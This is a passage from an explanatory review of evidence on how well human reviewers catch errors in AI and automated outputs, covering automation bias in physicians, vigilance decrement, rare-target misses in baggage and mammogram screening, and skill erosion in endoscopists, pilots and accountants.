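Language models give advice in prose, often with reasons. Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested how physicians handle such advice in a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of AI training, which covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted serious errors in three of the six recommendations.

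Three other physicians then marked the answers without knowing who had received the flawed advice. The preprint gives these results:

| Measure | Sound advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Correct leading diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

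The averages for the second group include three cases in which the advice was sound. If those physicians did as well on the sound cases as the control group did, they named the right diagnosis in about 62% of the cases with planted errors, much better than the radiologists did with wrong BI-RADS suggestions. Some of those correct diagnoses may have come from participants who never saw the error, because only about 70% of participants consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician.

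The trial had no group that worked without AI, so some of the gap between the two groups may come from losing good advice rather than believing bad advice. Sánchez adds that everyone in the trial had taken the training, so the trial can't be used to measure whether the training helped. The results do show that physicians could still be misled after 20 hours of instruction.

Physicians did worse when the task was to approve a draft. In a 2025 experiment by Biro and colleagues, primary care physicians answered patients' messages using AI-drafted replies, and some of the drafts contained factual errors or harmful omissions. On average, the physicians missed two thirds of the erroneous drafts, according to the PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Approving a draft is closer to the work of many human reviewers than solving a diagnostic puzzle is.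 The reviewer sees text that already looks finished, and sending it is the quickest option.

### Cases in which reviewers did well

Some reviewers catch most errors. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of electrocardiograms that a computer had wrongly read as showing atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians rejected the wrong reading in three quarters of cases. They accepted it in the rest, and as a result one patient in ten received unnecessary drugs.

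Human review has worked even better for dictated notes. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in clinical documentation, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. A clinician checking such a note was in the room and remembers what the patient said, so they have information that the software lacks. The child-welfare staff in Allegheny County had the same advantage.

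*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar finding outside medicine. It reanalyses an earlier experiment in which people working with a language model did better than either the model or people working alone. Much of the advantage probably came from people who already knew answers that the model lacked. That advantage shrinks as models gain knowledge. Separate information also isn't enough if people don't consult it. Skitka's students had instruments that were never wrong, but followed the computer anyway.

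Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, found a much lower rate of automation bias, about 7%. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with AI. An earlier review of other medical fields found rates between 6% and 11%. The 7% counts only judgements that were right at first and became wrong after the expert saw bad advice, so it doesn't mean that the experts caught 93% of the AI's errors. It leaves out cases where an expert was wrong alone and then accepted a wrong suggestion, even though the expert failed to catch an error in those cases too.

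Overall, the AI made the pathologists more accurate, which is the usual result. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies, 121 of which reported some kind of benefit from teams of clinicians and AI. In a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, described by Sánchez, radiologists supported by AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading by two radiologists. The AI also cut the reading workload by 44%. A radiologist can miss many of the software's errors and still find more cancers with it than without it.

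But these comparisons mostly show whether AI helps clinicians. To learn whether clinicians improve on the AI's results, researchers also have to test the AI alone. Strong and colleagues counted 67 diagnostic studies that compared clinicians with and without AI, and only 36 reported how the AI did by itself.

In one trial, fifty US physicians worked through difficult written cases, half of them with access to GPT-4. Sánchez reports that their median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 92%. The physicians who had the model failed to benefit from its good answers. Some may have rejected correct suggestions, and others may have asked the wrong questions, but the trial did not measure the reasons. A hospital that counted only the errors its doctors caught would not notice this loss.

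### What moves the catch rate

Experience helps clinicians catch wrong recommendations. In the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, very experienced radiologists caught more than twice as many wrong suggestions as beginners, although there were only five in the very experienced group. Among the pathologists, those with more experience relied less on the AI, as did those who had been more confident when working alone. But confidence while using the AI was associated with relying on it more, so a reviewer may feel sure of a decision because it matched the AI's recommendation. Experience does not always protect against error, as the British screening readers showed, and early evidence from colonoscopy suggests that experienced doctors may lose some of their skill once AI becomes routine.

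There is only weak evidence that a run of correct suggestions makes people more likely to trust a later wrong one. *Should artificial intelligence be used in conjunction with Neuroimaging*, a review article on Alzheimer's disease, describes a study in which the order of correct and incorrect diagnostic suggestions made no difference to whether physicians accepted the later ones. The same line of research found that physicians were more likely to accept a correct suggestion than to reject an incorrect one. According to the review, this is a sign that a suggested diagnosis may lead physicians to favour information that confirms what they already believe, which can cause errors.

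Fluent writing may make errors harder to catch, because a confident paragraph can make a guess look like knowledge, but Sánchez found no study that tested this directly. A proper test would give physicians the same error in polished and in clumsy prose, which the trial in Pakistan did not do. There is better evidence that omissions in a written draft are hard to spot. A reviewer can compare a wrong dose with the right one, but has to think of a missing allergy unprompted. Looking things up does not always help. When Recchia and colleagues let people without specialist knowledge research a model's answers online, the participants became more confident in those answers, including the wrong ones.

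The pathologists made half of their estimates under time pressure. Bad advice did not overturn their correct judgements any more often under this pressure, but the resulting estimates were further from the truth. They also gave the AI's figure more weight when hurried. Rosbach and colleagues note that other research on time pressure is mixed, with some people relying on automation more when hurried and others less. A reviewer with a few seconds per case is in a different position, because at some point there is too little time to form a judgement that the AI could overturn.

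Reviewers also do better when they are shown where errors are likely. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a later trial, gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, including planted errors in the advice for three cases. Half of the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation. They scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). However, three other language models had produced the ratings, so those models did part of the checking.

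### Willing experts and reviewers kept for status

The clinicians in these experiments appear to have been trying to get the answers right. They knew that researchers would score them, and some read mammograms while a camera tracked their eyes. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, they had fitting intentions and the power to change the result. They still missed between a quarter and four fifths of the errors, depending on the task. A radiologist who keeps a job because of the profession's influence may care deeply about finding tumours, but that will not be enough to make the review effective.

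Seniority does not ensure good oversight either. Senior clinicians are better reviewers than junior ones, but the most experienced group in the mammogram experiment missed more than half of the wrong suggestions. This weakens the appeal to experience that professions often use to defend their place in the loop.

None of these studies recorded why a reviewer had the job. They suggest roughly how often a willing expert catches a wrong recommendation, but a reviewer kept in the loop for the sake of their job or standing could do better or worse.

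David Lubarsky gave a rate of three wrong negatives in 10,000 for his hospitals. A radiologist who performed like the British readers would find about one of those three cancers after seeing the software's result and about two without seeing it. However, the software was wrong on 28 of the 60 cases in the British readers' test set, while Lubarsky's radiologists would read more than 3,000 negative scans, on average, for each error.

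## Can people stay alert when the machine is almost always right?

A radiologist who rechecks scans that good software has passed might go weeks without coming across an error. The Royal Air Force had a similar problem in the Second World War, when radar operators spent hours watching for faint echoes that rarely appeared, and missed some of them. The RAF asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study why.

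### Mackworth's clock

Mackworth built a plain dial with one pointer, which moved forward a step every second. Twelve times each half hour, at irregular intervals, it jumped two steps at once, and the person watching had to press a key. That was about one double jump for every 150 movements. In the results he published in 1948, people caught about 84% of the double jumps in the first half hour, 74% in the second and 72% in the fourth. Most of the fall came early. It is the classic example of the vigilance decrement.

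Other laboratories found lower detection rates and steeper declines. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a review of 75 years of this research, reproduces two early curves in which detection starts at around 70% and ends just above 50%. It also reports Mackworth's finding that a half-hour break, a telephone call during the session or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline. Urging people to be especially attentive had no effect, which is a problem for any organisation that relies on reminding its reviewers to be careful.

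### Tired, bored or less willing to report

Psychologists have long disagreed about the cause of this decline. According to resource theory, people do worse as they use up a limited supply of attention, so a fast stream of cases should make the decline worse. According to underload theory, the task is so monotonous that the mind wanders, so a slow stream should make it worse.

A third possibility is that people still notice as much as before but become less willing to report it. Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of such decisions, separates a person's sensitivity (how well they can tell a signal from everything else) from their criterion (how sure they must be before they respond). People miss more signals when they become less sensitive or adopt a stricter criterion, but only the stricter criterion also reduces false alarms. For a reviewer of AI outputs, a stricter criterion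 would lower both the catch rate and the false override rate, so it could reduce total errors if the machine is usually right.

People may adopt a stricter criterion simply because they learn how rare signals are. Klein and Feltmate describe a 1978 analysis in which the psychologist A. Craig looked at 30 studies and argued that people start out expecting too many signals, then report fewer as they learn how few there are. A new reviewer who has heard a lot about AI errors might adjust in the same way over the first few weeks.

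By the late 1970s, most experiments suggested that people miss more signals over time because they adopt a stricter criterion for reporting them. But a 1995 analysis of 138 experimental conditions found that sensitivity fell in the great majority of them. In 2016 Thomson and colleagues argued that much of this apparent loss was a statistical illusion. Many people in modern experiments raise almost no false alarms from the start. If they then become stricter, their false alarms can hardly fall further, so the only visible change is that they miss more signals, which looks like a loss of sensitivity.

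More recent work also considers lapses, moments when the person is not taking in the display at all. McCarley and Yamani (2021) found evidence of lower sensitivity, a stricter criterion and more lapses in the same data. But when another team applied their method to a larger dataset, they found evidence for lapses instead of lower sensitivity. Klein and Feltmate conclude that no single explanation will cover every case. They accept that people often become stricter, but think it would be a mistake to rule out lost sensitivity.

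The remedy for missed errors depends on their cause. If reviewers miss errors because they apply a strict criterion for flagging them, a manager can ask them to flag more doubtful cases, though they will also override more correct outputs. That would not help a reviewer who isn't paying attention when the wrong output appears.

### Rare errors are easy to miss from the start

Even a fresh reviewer may miss an error because errors are rare. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to search pictures of overlapping, semi-transparent objects for tools, a task like inspecting an X-rayed bag. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

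The table shows what would happen if reviewers missed AI errors at the same rates. The last column gives the false override rate above which reviewers would add more errors than they removed.

| AI error rate | Errors in 10,000 outputs | Caught | Missed | Break-even false override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 4,650 | 350 | 93% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 840 | 160 | 9.3% |
| 1% | 100 | 70 | 30 | 0.7% |

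When the AI's error rate falls from 10% to 1%, fewer errors get past the reviewer, so the better AI is still safer. But the reviewer catches 70 errors instead of 840, a twelvefold drop for a tenfold improvement in the AI. The reviewer also has much less room for needless changes. These figures are only an illustration, since searching pictures for tools is unlike checking a letter or a diagnosis.

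People may be much worse at detecting errors that occur less than once in a hundred cases. Mitroff and Biggs's *The ultra-rare-item effect* analysed millions of searches by people playing a baggage-screening game. Players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Lubarsky's rate of three wrong negatives in 10,000 is a fifth of that 0.15% threshold. Players had less practice with the rarest items, which may explain some of the difference, but reviewers also get less practice with an AI's rarest mistakes. A reviewer who is good at catching a program's usual errors could easily miss a kind they have hardly ever seen.

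According to *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026), people probably miss rare targets because they need more evidence before they report one and give up sooner when they have not found anything. Some misses may also be slips of the hand. In one experiment, people who could correct their last response caught many of their own mistakes. Wolfe's laboratory later found that the chance to correct responses did not remove the problem in a harder search more like real baggage screening.

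When targets become rare, people can also start to count more things as targets. When David Levari and colleagues (2018) showed participants fewer and fewer blue dots, the participants began to call purple dots blue. Cox examined the role of feedback in whether people widen a category this way or miss rare targets, as they usually do. This matters because reviewers of AI outputs often never learn which ones were wrong. Some might become fussier as errors become rarer, which would raise the false override rate.

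Reviewers kept for their status may be especially likely to work where errors are rare. As the AI improves, an employer who wants only to catch mistakes has a reason to move reviewers to the cases it still gets wrong. If a union contract or licensing rule fixes the post, the reviewer stays where errors have become rare. Under Katz's plan, radiologists would read only the mammograms that the software had flagged. Cancer is much more common in those, so radiologists might well catch a larger share of the cancers there than they would among the scans the software had passed.

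### Watching a machine while doing other work

Many reviewers also have other tasks. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh studied this problem in a flight simulation experiment published in 1993. People without pilot training had to keep a marker on target, manage the fuel and watch the engine gauges. Software dealt with most of the engine faults, but participants had to catch the ones it missed. The software missed the same share of faults throughout for some participants, while for others it alternated between good and poor performance every ten minutes.

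Participants caught about 33% of the faults their software missed when its reliability was constant, and about 82% when its reliability varied. The gap appeared after about 20 minutes. When watching the gauges was their only task, people caught nearly all the missed faults, whether the software's reliability was constant or varied. Evidently the participants could see the faults but turned their attention to other tasks once the software seemed predictable.

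In 2010 Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey used attention to explain both this complacency and automation bias. People have more to do than they can attend to, so they look where they expect to be needed and seldom check a machine that works well. Parasuraman and Manzey found this pattern in experts as well as novices, and concluded that simple practice does not cure complacency and instructions do not prevent automation bias. They add that a person may look at the right information without taking it in.

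If they are right, a doctor who approves AI drafts between appointments has a harder job than someone who only checks them. But a full-time checker has to keep watching for hours, which leads to the decline in attention that Mackworth found. An employer could have reviewers only check drafts for short periods, then switch them to different work.

Air traffic controllers also pay less attention when software monitors traffic for them. In a 2005 simulation, Ulla Metzger and Raja Parasuraman gave controllers a program that warned of aircraft on conflicting paths. The program helped while it worked, but when it missed a conflict, controllers were less likely to notice it than when they had no program. In an experiment from the late 1970s, 52 people each watched a simulated automated radar display for two hours, and they took longer to notice changes as the session went on. A controller who notices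 a conflict late may have too little time to separate the aircraft.

Airline pilots spend much of a flight watching the autopilot. In October 2009, two Northwest Airlines pilots flew more than 100 miles past their destination, Minneapolis, while discussing work schedules over their laptops. They realised only when a flight attendant called to ask when they would land. One incident cannot show how often pilots lose track, but these two did so even though their own safety depended on the flight.

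### Fake weapons in real bags

Airports deal with the rarity of real threats by showing fake ones to screeners, the officers who inspect X-ray images of bags. Threat image projection adds a stored X-ray picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag, typically for 1% to 4% of bags. When a screener reports a threat, the system immediately reveals whether it was fake. If it was, the screener inspects the bag again without the fake item. The system also tells screeners when they have missed a fake, and keeps their scores.

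The idea is older than airport screening. Schwaninger and Wales trace it to Donald Broadbent, a psychologist who wrote in 1964 about radar operators and industrial inspectors. An organisation could plant errors among AI outputs in much the same way.

Projection is a fairly good measure of how well screeners work. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million projected items shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They compared the scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which testers tried to smuggle real prohibited items through in their bags. Screeners who found more of the fakes also tended to find more of the real items. But screeners found only 79% of the real items, a lower rate than for the fakes, so an airport that treated projection scores as its real detection rate would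 overestimate its security.

Judging one person by projection takes a lot of data. On average, the airport needed about 125 projected items per screener to compare screeners roughly, and more than 200 for a score reliable enough to base consequences on, such as compulsory retraining. An office that planted one error a month among its AI outputs would learn very little about any single reviewer.

There is less evidence that projection makes screeners better at finding real weapons. At the European airport, the detection rate for fakes rose over the four years. Screeners may have become more skilled, the airport may have chosen better ones, or screeners may have learned to recognise the fake images. The data cannot separate these explanations, and there was no comparison group working without projection. There is some support from a laboratory study in 2007, in which Wolfe and colleagues found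 that short bursts of practice with many targets and full feedback helped people keep a good threshold for reporting a target afterwards, when targets were rare and feedback had stopped.

Projected items do not always look real. For instance, a bomb may lie at an odd angle to everything else in the tray. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, tested 83 professional screeners and found that these misaligned items were easier to detect. Almost one in six projected images contained one, but excluding those images would have raised the airport's miss rate for projected items only slightly, from 11.7% to an estimated 12.8%.

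A more worrying problem is that screeners may come to treat the job as a search for fakes. Buser and colleagues warn that if screeners encounter threats only through projection, they may wrongly assume a bag is safe once the system indicates that it contains no fake. The researchers therefore recommend frequent covert tests as well, so that screeners expect real threats too.

### Screeners with automatic detection

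Some airports also use software that marks possible explosives on the X-ray image, so screeners there review automated outputs. *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance* (Huegli, 2021) describes the "cry-wolf effect", in which people who get many false alarms begin to ignore alarms. More accurate software should reduce that problem, but if screeners trust it more, they may search less carefully when it marks nothing, as the British mammogram readers seem to have done.

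An alarm can also correctly flag a bag but mark the wrong object in it, an error called a miscue. Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, studied airport screeners whose software produced both miscues and false alarms. A miscue is dangerous because the screener may inspect the marked object, see that it is harmless and clear a bag that holds a weapon elsewhere.

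The way the software gives its advice may matter too. *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening* (Zhou, 2026) used a simulated subway checkpoint to compare a plain "danger" or "safe" alarm with a four-level rating and with an automated decision, each at three levels of reliability. A rating can help reviewers by separating the bags the software is sure about from those it barely passed. If the ratings are accurate, threats will be more common in the doubtful group, so a screener who concentrates on those bags will be searching for something less rare.

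### Do professionals do better?

Volunteers watching a dial have little reason to care what the pointer does. Klein and Feltmate accept that much vigilance research is somewhat unrealistic, and people who screen bags for a living might stay more alert.

Airport screeners do seem to keep up their performance for longer than the 20 minutes of X-ray inspection that European rules allow at a time, a limit that probably comes from laboratory work on vigilance. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023), in *Time on task and task load in visual inspection*, tested the limit at an international airport for four months. They let 22 screeners work for up to an hour at a stretch, while 19 others kept to about 20 minutes. The first group detected 85.5% of projected threats on average and the second 85.7%. Within the longer sessions, detection fell over time only when screeners had to inspect many images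 per minute.

An earlier airport study by Meuter and Lacherez, which Buser and colleagues describe, found the same pattern. Detection held steady when images came slowly. When screeners handled more than 5.4 images a minute, detection fell from 94% to 92% after 20 minutes and to 87% after 30 minutes.

Boredom does not easily explain these results, because it should do the most harm when there are few bags. Exhaustion does not fit well either, because the screeners in the four-month study got faster over time and sent fewer bags for a manual search. Buser and colleagues favour a newer theory that people save effort by deciding more quickly. A clerk reviewing a long queue of AI decisions might do the same, and an employer who looked only at speed would think the clerk's work had improved.

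But the screeners worked under good conditions. They could stop when tired, and their sessions averaged about 35 minutes. Projection also showed them a threat roughly once in every 45 images and gave immediate feedback, one of Mackworth's remedies. Few reviewers of AI outputs have any of these advantages. The study therefore shows that professionals under good conditions can stay alert for longer than laboratory experiments suggest, but it is weak evidence about a reviewer who waits weeks for an error.

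It also found that differences between individual screeners explained 5.5 times as much of the variation in detection as time on task, workload, time of day and date combined. An organisation that wants alert reviewers may gain more by choosing them well than by adjusting their breaks. But selecting reviewers by performance could be difficult if the post is meant to protect the people who already hold it.

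Experience gives less protection against the effects of rare threats. In *Why stop after 20 minutes?*, Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2020) tested professional screeners on an hour of simulated baggage screening. Changing how often threats appeared shifted how readily the screeners judged that a bag contained one, much as it does with volunteers.

The most direct evidence comes from breast screening. In 2013 Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Jeremy Wolfe reported adding 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of a hospital's screening service over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers, even though they had good reason to think a patient's life might depend on their answer. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half of them showed cancer, they missed only 12%.

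## Do reviewers lose the skill they need to check the machine?

Someone who spends years approving a machine's work may gradually forget how to recognise a mistake, unlike radiologists who miss more cancers when cancer is rare but still know what a tumour looks like. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) explained how operators of automated industrial plants could lose their skills, and much of her argument applies to anyone who checks a machine.

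### Bainbridge's argument

A designer who thinks people are unreliable will automate as much as possible. The operator then does the tasks the designer could not automate, watches the machine, and takes over when it fails.

Operators now seldom run the process by hand, so even experienced ones can lose their skill. Physical skills get worse without use, and so does knowledge, because people most easily recall what they use often. Operators also learn how a process behaves mainly by acting on it and seeing what happens, and classroom teaching cannot replace that.

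Operators take over from the machine when something has gone wrong, and they may have to do something unusual. This requires above-average skill from operators whose skill is now below average. They also lack a feel for the current state of the plant. Bainbridge notes that operators who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get one.

An organisation installs a computer because it makes certain decisions better than a person, then asks a person to check those decisions. The person cannot repeat the work at the computer's speed, so they can only judge whether the result seems acceptable. To do that, they must know what a good result looks like, which people usually learn by producing results themselves.

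Bainbridge also argued that skill is a large part of a worker's status, and that when a job shrinks to monitoring, workers may insist on high pay as the last symbol of a status the work no longer justifies. Status-retained reviewers could end up in a similar position. A profession that defends its place in the loop points to its members' expertise, which they gained by doing the task. If a law reserves the signature for them but lets software do the task, they may lose that expertise but keep their posts, and an argument that was true when legislators accepted it could be false ten years later.

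Whether reviewers keep the skill depends a lot on how they work. A radiologist who reads each mammogram before looking at the software's result is still practising, whatever the reason for the post, but one who just glances at the result and signs is not.

### Two colonoscopy studies that disagree

Bainbridge's argument included few measurements. Some of the best measurements since then come from colonoscopy, in which a doctor called an endoscopist passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark possible growths on the screen as the camera moves. The doctor has to spot any growths the software misses, so how well doctors find growths without AI is a reasonable guide to whether they could catch those misses.

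In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) found that Polish doctors detected fewer adenomas when working without AI after they had begun using it on other days. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) found no significant change among Norwegian doctors after their clinics took the AI away. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies.

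| | Poland | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Compared records from about three months before and three months after four centres introduced AI | Followed doctors at three clinics before, during and after AI use |
| Doctors | 19, all with more than 2,000 colonoscopies behind them | 6 with more than 1,000 colonoscopies behind them and 7 with 100 to 1,000 |
| Procedures | 1,443, all without AI | 5,013, including 1,739 with AI |
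| When the later unaided procedures took place | On AI-free days, while doctors still used AI on others | After the AI had gone |
| Measure | Share of colonoscopies with at least one adenoma or cancer | Share with at least one polyp that the doctor judged to be 5 mm or larger |
| Before and after | 28.4% and 22.4% | Experienced: 28.3% and 27.2%. Less experienced: 31.9% and 36.3% |
| Odds ratio, after against before (95% confidence interval) | 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89) | Experienced: 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12). Less experienced: 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34) |

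An odds ratio of 1 would mean no change, and a lower figure means that doctors found growths less often.

The Polish result is statistically clear, but something other than AI may have caused it. Poland suspended its national bowel screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study. The centres then had room for more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the analysis, including those with AI, rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Busier doctors may search less carefully, and patients from a waiting list may have fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for the patients' age and sex but had no record of how long each doctor spent inspecting the bowel. The gastroenterologist Margaret Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks the two groups of patients probably still differ despite the adjustment,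 and that the missing inspection times could matter a great deal.

The procedures done with AI give another reason for doubt. After AI was introduced, doctors using it found adenomas in 25.3% of patients. That was also lower than the 28.4% they had found before, though the difference was not statistically significant. Trials usually find that AI raises detection. Either the doctors had lost so much skill that the software could not make up for it, or the second group of patients had fewer adenomas to find.

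The decline was also surprisingly fast. These doctors averaged almost 28 years' experience, and the analysis includes only about 39 AI-assisted colonoscopies per doctor, although they also used AI in some cases that the study left out. Budzyń and colleagues argue that the skills of such experienced doctors were unlikely to change much in a few months. They use this argument to rule out ordinary drift over time, but it also makes a real loss of ability from AI less likely. Their explanation is that doctors who rely on AI become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it. That would be a change in effort or habit, which a doctor might reverse more easily than a loss of skill.

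The Norwegian study is larger and compares each doctor with themselves, but it could have missed a moderate loss. For the experienced doctors, the bottom of the confidence interval corresponds to a fall from about 28% to 23%, only slightly smaller than the fall in the Polish study. The study had less power for the less experienced doctors, because three of the seven did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. Their later patients were also older and less likely to have inflammatory bowel disease. Both differences make polyps more common, and the odds ratio in the table does not adjust for them. These doctors' first and last phases were about 17 months apart on average, so ordinary learning could have hidden some harm caused by the AI.

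The two teams also counted different things. The Norwegian measure leaves out polyps under 5 mm, so it would not show whether doctors had begun to miss only the smallest ones. That may be what happened in Poland, where the number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed, from 0.062 per colonoscopy before AI to 0.063 after. There were too few of them to be sure, but if the Polish doctors missed mainly small growths, the two results conflict less than they appear to.

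Pedersen and colleagues suggest that timing explains the difference. Their doctors had stopped using AI, while the Polish doctors were still switching between working with and without it, so the effect may fade once doctors stop using AI. But reviewers normally keep their software, so an effect that lasts as long as they use it would last for the rest of their careers.

A third study counts against that explanation. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed endoscopists for three years at a single centre that had installed AI in half of its examination rooms. Like the Polish doctors, they kept switching between working with and without AI, but their detection rate in the rooms without it did not decline. Doctors who had detected many adenomas before the AI was installed even improved. Again, though, three years is long enough for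 ordinary learning to hide a loss of skill.

The Polish and Norwegian results would both fit a fall of two to five percentage points. They would also fit no loss at all, if the change in patients or workload explains the Polish figures. A lasting loss much larger than five points looks unlikely among experienced doctors after a few months of AI. Sánchez, whose review relied on the Polish study for this question, rated the evidence as no more than a signal. Budzyń and two co-authors, replying to letters about their paper, said the paper was meant to generate hypotheses. None of the three studies tested doctors after ten years with AI or counted how many of the software's mistakes the doctors caught.

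### What pilots forget

Pilots have long worked with automation. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots had flown nearly 18,000 hours on average, mostly in highly automated aircraft. With the automation off, they could still read the instruments and control the aircraft fairly well, although only two said they ever practised with all the aids off.

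The pilots had more trouble with the thinking that flying requires. The researchers took away the computer that normally tracks the aircraft's position and moves the flight to its next step. Only one pilot then completed the descent, approach and climb away from the runway without a significant navigation error. Four failed to set the final course printed on their charts, and three descended below the minimum altitude.

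The researchers also made instruments fail after secretly disabling the system that would have warned the pilots. Almost all the pilots remarked that something was wrong. But when an altimeter began to lag, 12 of the 16 followed it away from their assigned altitude, even though other altimeters in the cockpit were working. A reviewer can likewise sense that an output is odd but fail to work out what is wrong with it.

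The study does not prove that automation caused these problems, because nobody had tested the same pilots years earlier and there was no comparison group of pilots who flew without automation. The pilots did say they had trained extensively in navigating this way. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more from the flight also made more navigation errors. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots keep their thinking skills if they actively follow what the automation is doing, but distractible pilots may simply make more mistakes.

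Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer had already found the same split between manual and mental skills in 1971. They trained people to fly on instruments and tested them again after four months without flying. Their control of the aircraft had held up surprisingly well, but their memory for procedures had deteriorated significantly. But in 2016 Haslbeck and Hoermann reported that long-haul pilots, who get less practice at landing, flew a manual approach less accurately than short-haul pilots.

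For most reviewers of AI outputs, thinking skills matter more than manual ones. A clerk who checks a benefit decision has to remember the rules, notice which one applies and work out what should happen next, which is closer to navigating an aircraft than to holding it level.

### An office that found out too late

*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) describes an accounting firm that had relied for years on software to track its clients' fixed assets, such as buildings and machinery. When the firm replaced the program with a less automated one, it found that its accountants could no longer do the work. This caused major problems for clients, according to iTnews' *AI and skillsets*.

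Rinta-Kahila and colleagues describe the loss of skill as a vicious circle. Staff rely on the software because it works, and both they and the firm become complacent. Staff then pay less attention to what the software is doing, stop keeping up their own knowledge and examine its results less closely. As their understanding declines, they depend on the software more. One accountant said that once a task is automated, you don't really "contemplate the deep origin of things".

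Staff and managers may not notice the loss of skill while the software works, because an accountant who understands the figures and one who doesn't will both approve correct accounts. A firm that judged its reviewers by the finished accounts could not tell the two apart until the software made a mistake or became unavailable.

This is one firm, and the researchers pieced together its decline afterwards, so the case shows that such a loss can happen but not how often. The people there also failed at doing a task unaided, which is harder than spotting an error in a finished result. Someone who can no longer prepare a depreciation schedule may still notice one that lists a delivery van as lasting 80 years. They are less likely to notice that the software has applied the wrong method to a plausible figure.

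Rinta-Kahila and colleagues accept that some skills should disappear. Few people need to change gears by hand if all cars are automatic. Losing a skill becomes a problem when workers remain responsible for a task they no longer understand. A human in the loop whose job is to catch errors is in that position.

Some professionals notice the change in themselves. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues, 2026) followed 42 staff for a year at a North American hospital system that had begun using AI to plan radiation treatment for cancer. Planning became 15% faster and staff reported more confidence. After a few months, though, one specialist said, "My intuition is rusting", and admitted to approving plans too quickly. Others feared becoming bystanders in their own practice. These are reports of how people felt, and a doctor who feels rusty could still catch a dangerous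 plan. But unlike most of the evidence from pilots, they come from people whose job was to review the software's proposals.

### People who never learned the task

When Bainbridge was writing, the people monitoring automated plants had once run them by hand. She also mentioned a concern that the new systems were "riding on their skills", which later generations of operators could not be expected to have.

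Before-and-after studies cannot detect a failure to learn a skill, since someone who never learned a task will do no worse at it after using AI. The Polish doctors were all veterans, and even the least experienced Norwegians had done at least 100 colonoscopies before the study began. Casner and colleagues warn that their encouraging results on hand-flying skills apply only to pilots who had already mastered them, and may not hold if airlines cut back on that training. The crew of Air France Flight 447 may also never have fully developed some of the skills they seemed to have lost.

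In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) compared doctors who trained in colonoscopy with and without AI, and found that those who had trained with it later did better on measures of quality. The software may have taught them what to look for by pointing out growths they would have missed. But the study had only six doctors, so one or two talented people could account for the difference.

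Endoscopy trainees also hold the camera and search the bowel themselves, while AI helps them look. A new clerk who starts by approving finished decisions never does the underlying task. The Polish and Norwegian studies provide little evidence about that clerk, who would need full training where an out-of-practice expert might need only a refresher.

Where reviewers are kept to protect a profession, the quality of review could therefore hold up for years and then fall as people retire. A rule that protects radiologists today keeps people who learned to read scans unaided, but in 30 years the same rule may protect people who have only ever seen scans with the software's marks on them. To keep the skill as well as the jobs, the profession would have to go on teaching people to do the task unaided, even though they will rarely do it that way.

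### Does regular practice help?

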